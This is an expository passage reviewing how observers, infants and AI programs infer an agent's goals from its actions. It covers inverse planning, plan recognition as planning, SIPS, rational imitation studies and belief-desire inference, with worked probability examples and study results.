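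People's judgements seem to follow this pattern. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models an agent's desires as simple goals combined with "and", "or" and "then". For each desire, the model lists every sequence of goals that would satisfy it. Someone who wants either coffee and milk or just tea, followed by a scone, has three options: tea and a scone; coffee, milk and a scone; or milk, coffee and a scone. The agent usually picks an option that takes little effort and carries it out efficiently. The prior favours desires that take fewer words to state.

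Thirty-three people saw 19 diagrams of an agent visiting one or more of three places over one or two days. For each diagram, they rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. In one diagram, the agent went to A and then to C, though the opposite order would have been just as easy. Participants rated "A then C" higher than "A and C". The model does the same, because two plans satisfy "A and C" and only one satisfies "A then C", so the ordered desire has twice the likelihood.

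A simpler model used the same prior but gave a desire a likelihood of 1 if the actions satisfied it and 0 otherwise. That model can't rank "A then C" above the other desire, since the actions satisfy both. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the full model. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.009 to 0.18, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Participants rated only the full model's top three desires, so the experiment could not reveal a popular answer that the model had ranked low.

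An observer that prefers the specific goal can go wrong if it forgets how many specific goals were possible. Suppose that, before watching, it gives a probability of 0.6 to the woman not caring where the bowl goes, and 0.1 to each of the four places she might want it. She puts it on the counter. The products are 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 for not caring and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for wanting it on the counter, so the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that she doesn't care is still 0.6, so the observer has learned only where she wants the bowl if she cares.

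An observer that considers the counter as a goal only after seeing the bowl there may assign the full 0.4 probability to that one goal. It then infers a probability of 0.73 that she wanted the bowl on the counter. If she had put the bowl in the sink, it would have been just as confident that she wanted it there.

The same correction applies to the order of visits. If "A and C", "A then C" and "C then A" each have a prior of 1/3, the probability that order matters is 2/3 both before and after the trip. If the agent makes the same trip on a second day, the probability rises to 4/5. Participants in the experiment also became more confident that the order mattered when they saw the trip twice.

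The extra support for a specific goal is real when the observer had reason to expect that goal in advance. Bakers want mixing bowls on counters more often than on chairs, so a bowl on the counter is some evidence of baking. The support is also real when the pattern would be a remarkable coincidence under the general goal, as with the mug and the coaster. For this reason, Zandonati and colleagues give their robot system a term that rewards specific goals.

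### Moved aside or put away

A robot that learns from video has to tell a person's goals from the steps taken to reach them. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a person moves a cracker box into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way.

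Their program tracks every object's position and divides the video into segments in which one object moves. For each segment, it records which predicate became true, such as IN(crackerbox, storage), and whether the movement cleared a path that a later movement used. If only one of these happened, the program takes that as the purpose. If both did, it compares them by inverse planning.

The method calculates how much effort the movement would have wasted under each purpose. The waste is the effort of the path the object took, plus the least effort needed to get from its end point to the condition, minus the least effort needed to reach the condition from the start. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−waste).

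Suppose moving the box takes 1 unit of effort for every 10 cm. The box has to move 10 cm to be out of the bowl's way and 30 cm to reach the storage area. The person moves it 30 cm, which takes 2 units more than clearing the path requires but no more than storing the box requires. The ratio is e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of storing it. If the storage area began after 10 cm and the bowl needed 30 cm of clearance, the same movement would favour clearing the path by 7.4 to 1.

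In these cases the cost of the actual path is the same under both purposes and cancels out, so the comparison depends only on which condition was harder to reach. A direct push and a wandering one therefore give the same answer. This method also favours the more demanding explanation and has the same weakness. Someone who shoves the box well clear of the bowl out of caution will seem to have wanted it in storage.

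After the comparison, the program also removes from the goal any condition that was only a precondition for something the person did later. For example, someone may put a bowl on the stove to cook what is in it and then bring it back to serve, so having the bowl on the stove is not part of the final goal.

Huang and colleagues tested the program on 96 videos of people cooking soup or spam in a mock kitchen. In every task, an object initially blocked one of the steps, and in half of the tasks the goal included putting that object in a new place. The last column of the table gives the share of videos for which the inferred goal was exactly right.

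| Method | Precision | Recall | Exact goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Every predicate the person achieved, minus preconditions | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Statistics linking changes to goals | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| The program without the path-clearing explanation | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| The full program | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

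The last frame contained nearly everything the person wanted, along with more than twice as many things the person did not want. Listing what the person achieved removed most of these extras but still included obstacles. Considering whether a movement cleared a path raised the share of goals inferred exactly from 0.29 to 0.47. The two methods that learned from examples had fewer than 50 training videos, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do with more.

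The full program still got more than half of the goals wrong in some way. The test also suited the program. The researchers told the demonstrators which goal to achieve, and Huang and colleagues assume that demonstrators try to make their goals clear, which a person cooking alone doesn't try to do.

They also showed why the distinction matters for a robot. In one video, the demonstrator moved a sugar box out of the way before cooking spam, and the program did not include the box in the goal it inferred. In a real kitchen, where a sugar box was present but not in the way, the robot cooked the spam without touching the box.

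### Infants and the head touch

The infants who copied an adult by switching on a light with their foreheads faced the same kind of choice. The adult could have used her head only as a means, because the situation forced her to, or because using it was part of what she meant to do.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király ran that experiment in 2002. Of the 13 infants who saw the adult with her hands free, 69% copied the head action, compared with 21% of the 14 who saw her holding a blanket around herself. The researchers called this *rational imitation*. On their account, infants ignored the head action when the blanket explained it, but copied it when her hands were free because they assumed she had some other reason for using her head.

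Later work has disputed this explanation, and two of the original researchers have revised it. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that it counted both results as evidence of rationality. It held that infants who didn't copy the head action judged it unnecessary, while those who did assumed there was a hidden reason for it, so no result could have counted against the theory. The explanation also left a puzzle, because the infants who copied the head action had easier means available and all of them used their hands as well.

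Király and colleagues now think that infants copy an inefficient action when an adult seems to be teaching them. They repeated the experiment with 69 infants. For some, the adult made eye contact and called the infant's name. For others, she came in and used the lamp without interacting with them. The blanket made a significant difference only when she had communicated with the infant.

In a second experiment, with 45 infants, the adult always communicated and had her hands free. Infants copied her much less if she stopped just short of the lamp and it never lit up. A week later, they copied her about as often when she was out of the room as when she was there, which suggests they were not just trying to please her.

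Of the 28 infants in the first experiment who used their heads, only three began with the forehead. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, and eight brought their heads close without touching the lamp. They seem to have learned the condition that the head should touch the lamp, and found their own ways to meet it. In the terms used for final-state goals, the infants who saw free hands added a predicate to the goal.

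Two rival explanations don't assume that infants reason about efficiency. One is that seeing an action automatically activates the infant's own matching movements, and infants copy the actions their bodies can manage. The other, which Beisert and colleagues proposed in 2012, is that the blanket distracts infants from the head action. According to the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, infants who had five minutes to get used to the blanket copied the head action about 70% of the time even though the adult's hands were occupied. If they had been reasoning about her hands, getting used to the blanket should not have had this effect.

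Király and colleagues reply that neither explanation predicts that communication would matter. They also found that infants who copied the head action had not watched the adult any longer than those who didn't. But in their experiment, the infants in the non-communicating group sat about two metres from the lamp instead of one and had a parent playing with them, so communication was not the only difference. The experiment also doesn't explain the result with the familiar blanket.

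The evidence that infants copy selectively is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so by judging efficiency. The experiments in which infants looked longer at needless jumps are more direct evidence that infants can judge efficiency, since they do not depend on what infants choose to copy.

### Jekyll and Hyde

Even after an observer has separated ends from means, each end may be a means to a further end. For example, a woman grasps a plate to put it on the table, puts it there to set a place for a guest, and sets the place because she wants to repair a friendship.

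*What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* (Jacob, 2008) distinguishes several levels of intention. A *motor intention* guides a movement, such as pressing a switch with a finger. A *prior intention* is what the movement is for, such as turning on the light. A *social intention* is to affect another person. The same motor intention can serve many prior intentions. For example, someone who grasps an apple may intend to eat it, give it to her daughter, throw it away or draw it.

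Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, used the idea to criticise a popular theory about *mirror neurons*. These are brain cells, first found in monkeys, that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. On that theory, an observer understands an agent's intention by internally replaying the agent's movements. Their example is a surgeon, Dr Jekyll, who operates on anaesthetised patients. As the sadist Mr Hyde, the same man makes the same cuts in victims who are awake. The argument runs as follows:

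1. Jekyll and Hyde make the same movements, guided by the same motor intention.
2. Their further intentions are opposite. Jekyll wants to cure the patient, and Hyde wants to enjoy the victim's pain.
3. An observer who only replays the movements gets the same result in both cases.
4. So replaying movements is not enough to identify a further intention.

Jacob adds that replaying is not necessary either, because infants attribute goals to circles and triangles, whose movements they cannot match with their own bodies.

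In Bayesian terms, the first premise is that the movements are equally likely under both intentions. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, deny this. They cite experiments in which people's intentions changed how they moved. People who grasped a bottle to pour from it extended their middle and ring fingers more than people who were going to throw it, pass it or put it elsewhere. In other experiments, observers who saw only an arm reaching for an object could tell whether the person was cooperating, competing or acting alone. In one study, observers could tell social from individual movements when they saw only three points of light, on the wrist, thumb and index finger.

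These results weaken the first premise, but how much an observer can learn from the differences in movement is uncertain. In a 2013 study by Naish and colleagues, people could not tell whether someone was reaching for food to eat it or to put it down until they had seen part of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues object that the researchers did not choose the clips for visible differences in movement. But the experiment with the arm used clips chosen as typical of each intention, which makes the task easier than it is in everyday life. The prediction that Dr Watson could recognise Hyde in an operating theatre by the way he reaches for the scalpel goes well beyond what experiments on grasping bottles have shown.

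Another reply relies on context. Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the intentions of others with one's own mirror neuron system*, hold that ascribing an intention means inferring the agent's next goal, and that the motor system does this automatically. They showed people a hand grasping a mug, either at a table set for tea or among the leftovers after tea. A frontal area associated with mirror neurons was more active when the scene suggested drinking than when it suggested clearing up. The same scenes without a hand did not produce this difference. Jacob answers that the result is a correlation. Viewers may have first worked out the intention from the cups and biscuits, and the motor system may then have responded to that conclusion.

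The argument is weaker against an observer that uses inverse planning, because such an observer considers the state of the world as well as the movements. Jekyll's plan requires an anaesthetic and Hyde's is ruined by one, so if the state includes ANAESTHETISED(patient), the same cut is likely under Jekyll's intention and pointless under Hyde's. Similarly, the same finger movement can turn a light on or off, but anyone who can see the lamp knows which has happened.

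The argument still holds when two different goals behind an action would lead to the same plan in the same circumstances. A surgeon may operate out of kindness or for the fee, and the woman may set a place for a friend or for an inspector. If nothing in the kitchen distinguishes these goals, a model of her planning can't distinguish them either, and the observer must rely on its prior.

How far up this chain an observer needs to go depends on how it will use the answer. A helper that knows only that she wants a plate on the table can fetch one in any kitchen that has plates. If all the plates are broken, it needs to know that she was setting a place for someone to eat so that it can bring a bowl instead.

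## Scoring goals with a planner when agents make mistakes

The maze models calculate the cost of reaching each goal from every square. A kitchen has far too many possible states for that, but a planner doesn't need to examine them all, because it only has to find one good sequence of actions from the current state. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how to use a planner to infer goals. Earlier systems mostly compared an agent's actions with a handwritten library of plans. When a goal combines several predicates, such as finishing two chores, the library may not include the best way to do them together, but a planner can work out a joint plan when needed.

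### Cheapest plans with and without the observed actions

The 2009 method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the same order. The plan can have other actions in between, which allows for actions the observer missed. In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions, but only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed ones, so the method rejects the other two words.

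An ordinary planner can run this check with a small addition to the state. Each observed action gets a marker, a predicate that becomes true when the agent performs the action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner first solves for the goal alone, then for the goal plus all the markers. If both plans cost the same, the goal stays. (The automaton that remembers whether a bell has rung uses the same idea of storing the past in the state.)

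This filter assumes a perfect agent, and one wasted step can eliminate every candidate. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), the same researchers describe an agent that crosses a grid towards one of six goals by a route that isn't the shortest to any of them. The 2009 method rejects all six, so they replaced the filter with a likelihood.

Let O be the observed actions, c(g, O) the cost of the cheapest plan for goal g that includes them, and c(g, not O) the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Each kind of plan gets a weight of exp(−β × cost), and the two probabilities have to add up to 1. This gives:

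P(O | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × [c(g, O) − c(g, not O)]))

Suppose the lowest-cost plan for a goal has a cost of 12 with the observed actions and 10 without them. With β = 1, the likelihood is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 0.12. If the lowest plan cost for a second goal is 10 either way, its likelihood is 0.5. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.19 for the first goal and 0.81 for the second.

In the grid example, the agent's first six steps lengthen the route to goal A by 3.17 units and the route to goal C by only 0.83. With β = 1, those steps are about 7.5 times as likely under C as under A. The agent's actual goal is E, which becomes clearly the most likely after eleven steps.

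Comparing the observed actions with plans that avoid them can distinguish between goals that would score equally if the actions were compared only with the optimal plan. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up. One goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The step is on a shortest route to all three. But an agent going to either side goal could just as well have started with a sideways step, while avoiding the step up would add 2 steps to the route to the middle goal. With β = 1 and equal priors, the likelihoods are 0.88 for the middle goal and 0.5 for each of the others, so the middle goal's posterior is 0.47.

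The formula considers only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good plans there are. In the kitchen, the bowl blocked the plate and the woman could have moved the bowl to any of four equally easy places, so the probability of her choosing the counter was 1/4 if she wanted only the plate. The formula gives 1/2, because a plan that uses the counter is as good as one that uses the sink. The evidence that she also wanted the bowl on the counter can therefore be at most two to one, whereas the full calculation gave four to one. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plans of the two kinds aren't equally good. Household tasks often don't meet the second condition.

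The more recent *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) compares the observations with a distribution over many estimated solution paths rather than with two optimal plans. It still treats behaviour as evidence for a goal to the extent that the behaviour resembles what an agent with that goal would sensibly do.

### Ties and dead ends

Two goals tie when the observed actions fit the optimal plans for both equally well. This happens, for example, if the bowl was on the counter all along and the goals differ only in whether the woman wanted it there.

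Ramírez and Geffner counted how many goals tied for the highest probability in several test domains. When the goal was one of 20 words and the observer saw only a tenth of the agent's actions, an average of six words tied. When the observer saw every action, the average was 1.13. In a kitchen domain, the observer saw only when a cook took an object or used an appliance, and had to infer whether the meal was breakfast, lunch or dinner. Once the observer had seen half of these actions, the true meal was always among the most likely, but an average of 1.47 meals still tied after the observer had seen them all.

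Those results come from a planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan, which took about 35 minutes for a word problem with every action visible. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but the true word was among its top answers only 73% of the time. Any error in the planner's costs changes the likelihood. With β = 1, overestimating one cost by 2 can lower a likelihood from 0.5 to 0.12. Each goal also requires two plans, so scoring all the candidate goals in Watch-And-Help would take about 22,000 plans.

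Test results for these methods can also depend on which planner produced the demonstrations, as they did in Watch-And-Help. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) keeps the 2009 definition of the task but generates several plans for a goal to address this problem.

A more basic problem is that the formula fails when the agent can no longer reach its goal. Suppose the woman drops the only plate and it breaks. No plan that includes the drop ends with a plate on the table, so the cost of including it is infinite and the likelihood of her true goal is zero for any positive β.

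### When the final state misleads

An agent can fall short of its goal in at least three ways. It may make a mistake while carrying out a good plan, like the woman who drops the plate. The plan itself may be bad, as when a cook uses up the eggs on pancakes before starting the cake that needed them. Or the agent may act sensibly on a false belief, like someone who moves a bowl to reach a plate that isn't behind it. In each case, an observer that considers only goals the final state satisfies will reject the true goal.

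Even toddlers seem able to recognize the goal behind a failure of the first kind. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five specially built toys, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough and a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder. Some infants saw an adult complete an act with each toy, while others saw him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the beads fell outside the cylinder, and he showed no sign of disappointment. The infants then had 20 seconds with each toy.

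| What the infants saw | Trials in which they performed the act |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Three failed attempts | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| The adult handling the toy without attempting the act | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The beads always ended up on the table, yet the infants put them in the cylinder. In a second experiment, 60 infants watched either a person try to pull the dumbbell apart and slip, or a mechanical device make roughly the same movements. Of the infants who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age interpret people's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

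In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) questioned whether the infants had inferred a goal. A failed attempt also brings the right parts of a toy close together, which may be enough to suggest what the toy does. In one of their conditions, infants saw each toy before and after the act, but a screen hid the adult's movements. In another, they saw the relevant parts next to each other but no attempt to combine them. Within the 20 seconds, both groups performed the act as often as infants who had seen failed attempts or a full demonstration.

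An infant can therefore produce the right result without working out what the adult wanted. This doesn't show that the infants in the original experiment did so, and an explanation based only on the toys doesn't easily account for the results with the mechanical device, which moved the dumbbell in much the same way. But that comparison used only one toy, and infants may learn less from an unfamiliar machine. In 1999, Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated the main result with 18-month-olds but not with 12-month-olds, so whatever the ability is, it appears later than the expectation that agents will act efficiently.

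### Modelling an agent that plans badly

The softmax rule treats each mistake as a separate slip. Suppose a poor plan takes an agent six steps in the wrong direction. If each wrong step has a probability of 0.12, the likelihood of all six is about three in a million. But if the agent made one bad decision, with a probability of 0.1, and then followed its plan exactly, the likelihood is 0.1. An observer who assumes separate slips would reject the true goal, while one who allows for a single planning mistake would keep it.

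Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the second kind of model and an algorithm to go with it, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Their model agent behaves as follows:

1. It draws a random limit on how many states it will examine before acting. The average was 38 in the main tests.
2. It searches forward from its current state. It usually examines the states that are cheap to reach and look close to the goal, but there is some randomness in its choices.
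3. When it hits the limit, it adopts the path to the last state it selected. This is a *partial plan*, which may stop well short of the goal.
4. It carries out the plan, then searches again from wherever it is. It also searches again if it reaches a state that the plan didn't anticipate.

The observer runs many copies of this agent as hypotheses, each with its own goal and plan. The main tests used ten hypotheses for each candidate goal.

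1. After each of the agent's moves, the observer extends only the plans that have run out. It never has to plan all the way to every goal in advance.
2. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by how well the predicted state matches the observed one. The match allows for a little noise, so a small discrepancy doesn't eliminate a hypothesis.
3. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the observer drops the light ones and copies the heavy ones.
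4. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

A correct goal can disappear in the third step if the observer gave it the wrong plans. An optional repair step brings back goals close to the agent's current state, or changes a hypothesis's plan from about the point where its predictions went wrong. The program needs this step to handle badly flawed plans, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out of their timed tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

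### The key used too early

In one example, an agent in the grid world with three gems and single-use keys wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. A good plan would be to collect the two keys at the bottom of the maze first. Instead, the agent picks up a nearer key, walks past the door to the red gem and uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It can then no longer reach any of the three gems.

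SIPS is uncertain among the three gems when the agent picks up the key. It rules out red when the agent passes the red gem's door, and settles on blue when the agent turns towards the first blue door. It still favours blue after the key is gone, because the model's search uses a distance to the gem that ignores doors. The model therefore predicts mistakes like this one, where a partial plan gets nearer to the blue gem but wastes the key.

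Two other methods fail on this example. One, a version of plan recognition as planning tested by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, compares the optimal way to complete the agent's path with the optimal plan from the start. Once the agent is stuck, this method gives all three gems the same probability, including red, which it had already ruled out. In another failed trajectory, where the agent can still get the yellow gem, it infers that yellow was the goal all along.

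The other method, *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, computes a softmax rule for each goal in advance, as the maze models do. It favours the red gem throughout. The method discounts more distant rewards, which in this model makes purposeful steps towards distant gems less probable. This gives red an early advantage that later steps reduce but do not remove.

### Accuracy, speed and agreement with people

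Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger across a small grid, the gem mazes, the lettered blocks, and a computer network on which a hacker may attack up to ten servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a trajectory, with the average computing time per step in brackets. One version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it advance access to the states that would occur in the test.

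| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, told the test states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Blocks | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Network | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The ordinary version of inverse reinforcement learning did best on the taxi domain, which has only 125 states. In the gem and network domains it did no better than guessing, because there were too many states for its calculation to finish. The programs were written in different languages and ran on different computers, so small differences in running time mean little, but some of the differences are more than a hundredfold.

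Plan recognition as planning was the most accurate method on most measures. When agents behaved imperfectly, it ranked the true goal first in 83% to 100% of cases at the same point, depending on the domain, compared with 67% to 97% for SIPS. But it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step, because it finds a complete new plan for every goal after every move. Most of the domains also don't allow irreversible mistakes, so these averages hardly measure what SIPS was built to do, and the evidence for SIPS's main advantage comes from a handful of examples.

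Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to judge an agent's goal every six steps in ten gem trajectories, six of them flawed or failed. SIPS's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the version of inverse reinforcement learning that was given the test states. The gap was clearest when an agent walked back for a key it had left behind. People and SIPS quickly revised their estimates of its goal, whereas the other method treated the return as a series of random steps. This pilot study had only eight participants (five, according to the supplement), so it supports the general pattern better than the exact figures.

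In another small test, five people controlled the agent. SIPS ranked their true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks, even though its planning model was not designed around these players.

In all of these tests, the observer had a complete list of 3 to 20 possible goals. This version of the search can only choose from that list, while later versions propose goals as they run.

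### When the agent is wrong about the world

In SIPS, an agent fails because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. But however far ahead an agent plans, it can still go to the wrong place if it has a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this with animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, so at least one is always absent.

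In the main example, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back to the Korean truck. People say that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though that truck never appears in the scene. An observer who looked only at where he ended up would say he wanted Korean food.

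In the model that reproduces this inference, the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions by a softmax rule that weighs the food it expects to get against the steps it has to take. The observer considers many combinations of initial beliefs and preferences and calculates how well each explains the path. For example, someone who preferred the Lebanese truck and believed it was behind the building would have stayed there, and someone who liked Korean food best would not have gone to look.

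Sixteen people judged the student's preferences and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The table gives the correlations between their average ratings and four models.

| Model | Preferences | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The agent already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A rule based on which way the agent moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

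Removing the agent's false beliefs from the model also makes its judgements of preferences worse. If the student knew that the Mexican truck was absent, an observer could infer nothing about his liking for Mexican food from his walk around the building. Removing the effort of walking has a similar effect, because a detour shows that the agent wanted something only if the detour took effort.

The simple rule about movement matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, but it had ten weights fitted to the ratings and did worst on preferences. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within each type, the full model's predictions of preferences had almost no relation to people's ratings. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore evidence that the model's predictions match people's ratings across the seven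 types, but not that they match on the details of each path. For beliefs, the model did explain some of the variation within types.

In a second experiment, participants knew the agent's preferences but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer from its path where each cart was. Although the researchers had not designed the model for this task, its correlation with people's answers was 0.91. The movement rule, fitted again with 48 weights, reached only 0.61.

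People use the same kind of reasoning when pursuing their own goals. In the game from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, a player needs an amulet that only one of several wizards has, and can watch another agent that knows where it is, for a small penalty. A model that jointly infers the other agent's goal and beliefs predicted how long people would watch, with a correlation of 0.83. On one map, people watched for about three steps, until the agent turned towards one wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, the same turn was less informative, and people watched for seven steps. On average, people watched slightly longer than the model predicted, perhaps because they wanted to be sure that the agent's last step wasn't a mistake.

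### Two empty cupboards

Suppose a woman opens two empty cupboards and leaves them open, then takes a plate from a third and puts it on the table. An observer who assumes that she knew where the plate was must explain the first two openings as either mistakes or part of her goal. If she opens a cupboard pointlessly one time in twenty, the probability of two such mistakes is 1/400. If she also wanted those two cupboards open, she had three things to do, in any of six orders, so the probability of this order is 1/6. The evidence therefore seems to favour a wish for open cupboards by about 67 to 1.

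The observer can also consider that she may not have known where the plate was. A woman searching three cupboards at random opens them in this order with probability 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/6. Both explanations make her actions equally likely, so their relative probability depends only on the priors. If one person in five doesn't know where the plates are, and one in a thousand wants two empty cupboards left open, ignorance is 200 times as probable.

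Other details can support the same conclusion. If she closes each cupboard after looking inside, wanting the cupboards open can't explain what she did. If she is a guest, it was already more likely that she didn't know where the plate was. But if she takes the plate first and opens the empty cupboards afterwards, she can't have been looking for the plate.

### Goal, belief and skill

A single trajectory depends on what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it plans, so an observer who revises a guess about one of these has to reconsider the others. Suppose a plate is in plain view on a drying rack. A woman moves a bowl from the shelf to the counter, then takes the plate from the rack and puts it on the table. She may have wanted the bowl on the counter, she may have thought the plate was behind the bowl, or she may have planned badly and moved the bowl for no good reason.

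The table compares these explanations using the numbers from the earlier bowl example. The prior odds are nine to one that she wants only the plate, she could put the bowl in any of four equally easy places, and she makes a pointless move one time in twenty unless the table gives another figure. The last column gives the posterior probability that she wanted the bowl on the counter.

| What the observer assumes about her | Probability that she wanted the bowl there |
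|---|---|
| She certainly knew where the plate was | 0.82 |
| There was a 10% chance that she thought it was behind the bowl | 0.63 |
| There was a 50% chance that she thought so | 0.39 |
| A 10% chance again, but she wastes an action one time in four | 0.43 |

Her actions are the same in every row. An observer who is certain that she was well informed and careful can explain the bowl only by her goal, and so will be too confident about what that goal is.

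The models in this section avoid part of the problem by making a fixed assumption about either the agent's beliefs or its planning. SIPS infers goals and flawed plans but assumes that the agent knows the maze. The food-truck model infers goals and beliefs but assumes that the agent plans well apart from random slips. Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of their analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the agent did in them. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its irrationality.

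Watching how agents of the same kind usually behave can give a better assumption about their skill. *GRAIL* (2026) does this with *imitation learning*, training a program to reproduce recorded behaviour rather than treating every departure from the best plan as noise. This improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when agents behaved suboptimally, but when they behaved optimally it did no better than methods that expect optimal behaviour, and sometimes slightly worse.

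Recordings of other agents help less in explaining why this agent made a mistake. The agent that wasted its key may have seen the second door and failed to think ahead, or it may have planned well but thought the maze had only one door. It would have taken the same path either way. To prevent the next mistake, a helper has to know which explanation is right, because an agent that failed to think ahead needs a better plan, while one that didn't know about the door only needs to be told about it.

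## Where the candidate goals come from

SIPS and the other planner-based methods score goals from a supplied list. The field usually defines the task this way. For example, *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines it as choosing from a set of possible goals that includes the correct one. A guest watching a woman take a bowl and a plate from a shelf has no such list and must think of possible goals, such as setting the table, baking or dusting the shelf, before judging which fits her actions.

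### Thinking of a goal and judging how probable it is

An observer without a list of candidate goals has to propose goals worth scoring and give each one a prior. These two steps are easy to confuse because common goals usually come to mind first. But improbable goals can also come to mind easily, and the observer may never think of some that are fairly probable.

A program can keep the two jobs apart by correcting for how readily it proposes each goal:

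weight of a proposed goal = prior × likelihood ÷ probability of proposing it

Suppose an observer sees someone boil a kettle and thinks that making tea and filling a hot-water bottle are equally probable goals that explain the boiling equally well. Tea comes to mind more easily, so eight of the observer's ten proposals are tea and two are the hot-water bottle. The likelihood is the same for both goals and can be left out, so each proposal's weight is the goal's prior probability divided by the probability of proposing it. That is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for each tea proposal and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for each hot-water bottle proposal. Each goal has a total weight of 5, so the observer's habit of thinking of tea doesn't affect its conclusion.

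The correction has no effect on a goal that the observer never proposes. If each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of being a particular goal, a batch of ten will leave that goal out about 35% of the time.

The prior matters most when there is a single demonstration, because each further demonstration multiplies in another likelihood but the prior enters only once. When the bowl blocked the plate, one demonstration favoured the larger goal, which included having the bowl on the counter, by four to one, too little to overcome a prior of nine to one against it. Three such demonstrations would favour the larger goal by 64 to 1, enough to overcome that prior.

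### Completing a word

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* extends SIPS so that it proposes its own candidate goals, based on the subgoals an agent has already reached. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may be partway through making tea, and an observer who knows what people usually do with boiled water can think of tea without checking every possible goal.

The researchers tested this with Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom. After each move, the program does the following:

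1. It completes the tower the agent has just added to, using statistics about which letters follow one another in English words. If the tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program considers whether the agent moved the last block to reach one underneath.
2. It simulates how an agent with each newly proposed goal would have acted from the start, and weights the goal by how well this explains the actual moves.
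3. It reweights its earlier proposals and keeps a small number of goals, as the original SIPS does.

Suppose the agent puts I on top of N, which is already on K. The tower now reads "ink", and "pink" comes to mind. Then the agent puts T on top of P. An observer that only completes words will still propose "pink", because adding P to "ink" spells it. But an agent who wanted "pink" would have to take T off P, so putting it there would have been a wasted move. Inverse planning therefore gives "pink" a low weight, and the program soon drops it.

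### How people guess the word

In the experiment, 100 people each watched eight of the 16 scenarios, so 50 people saw each scenario. The experimenters told them only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario.

The animation paused several times so participants could add guesses or remove ones they no longer believed. If their list included the right word, they earned a bonus divided by the number of guesses on it, which discouraged long lists. The researchers treated a list of four guesses as giving each a probability of 1/4.

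The scenarios fell into four conditions:

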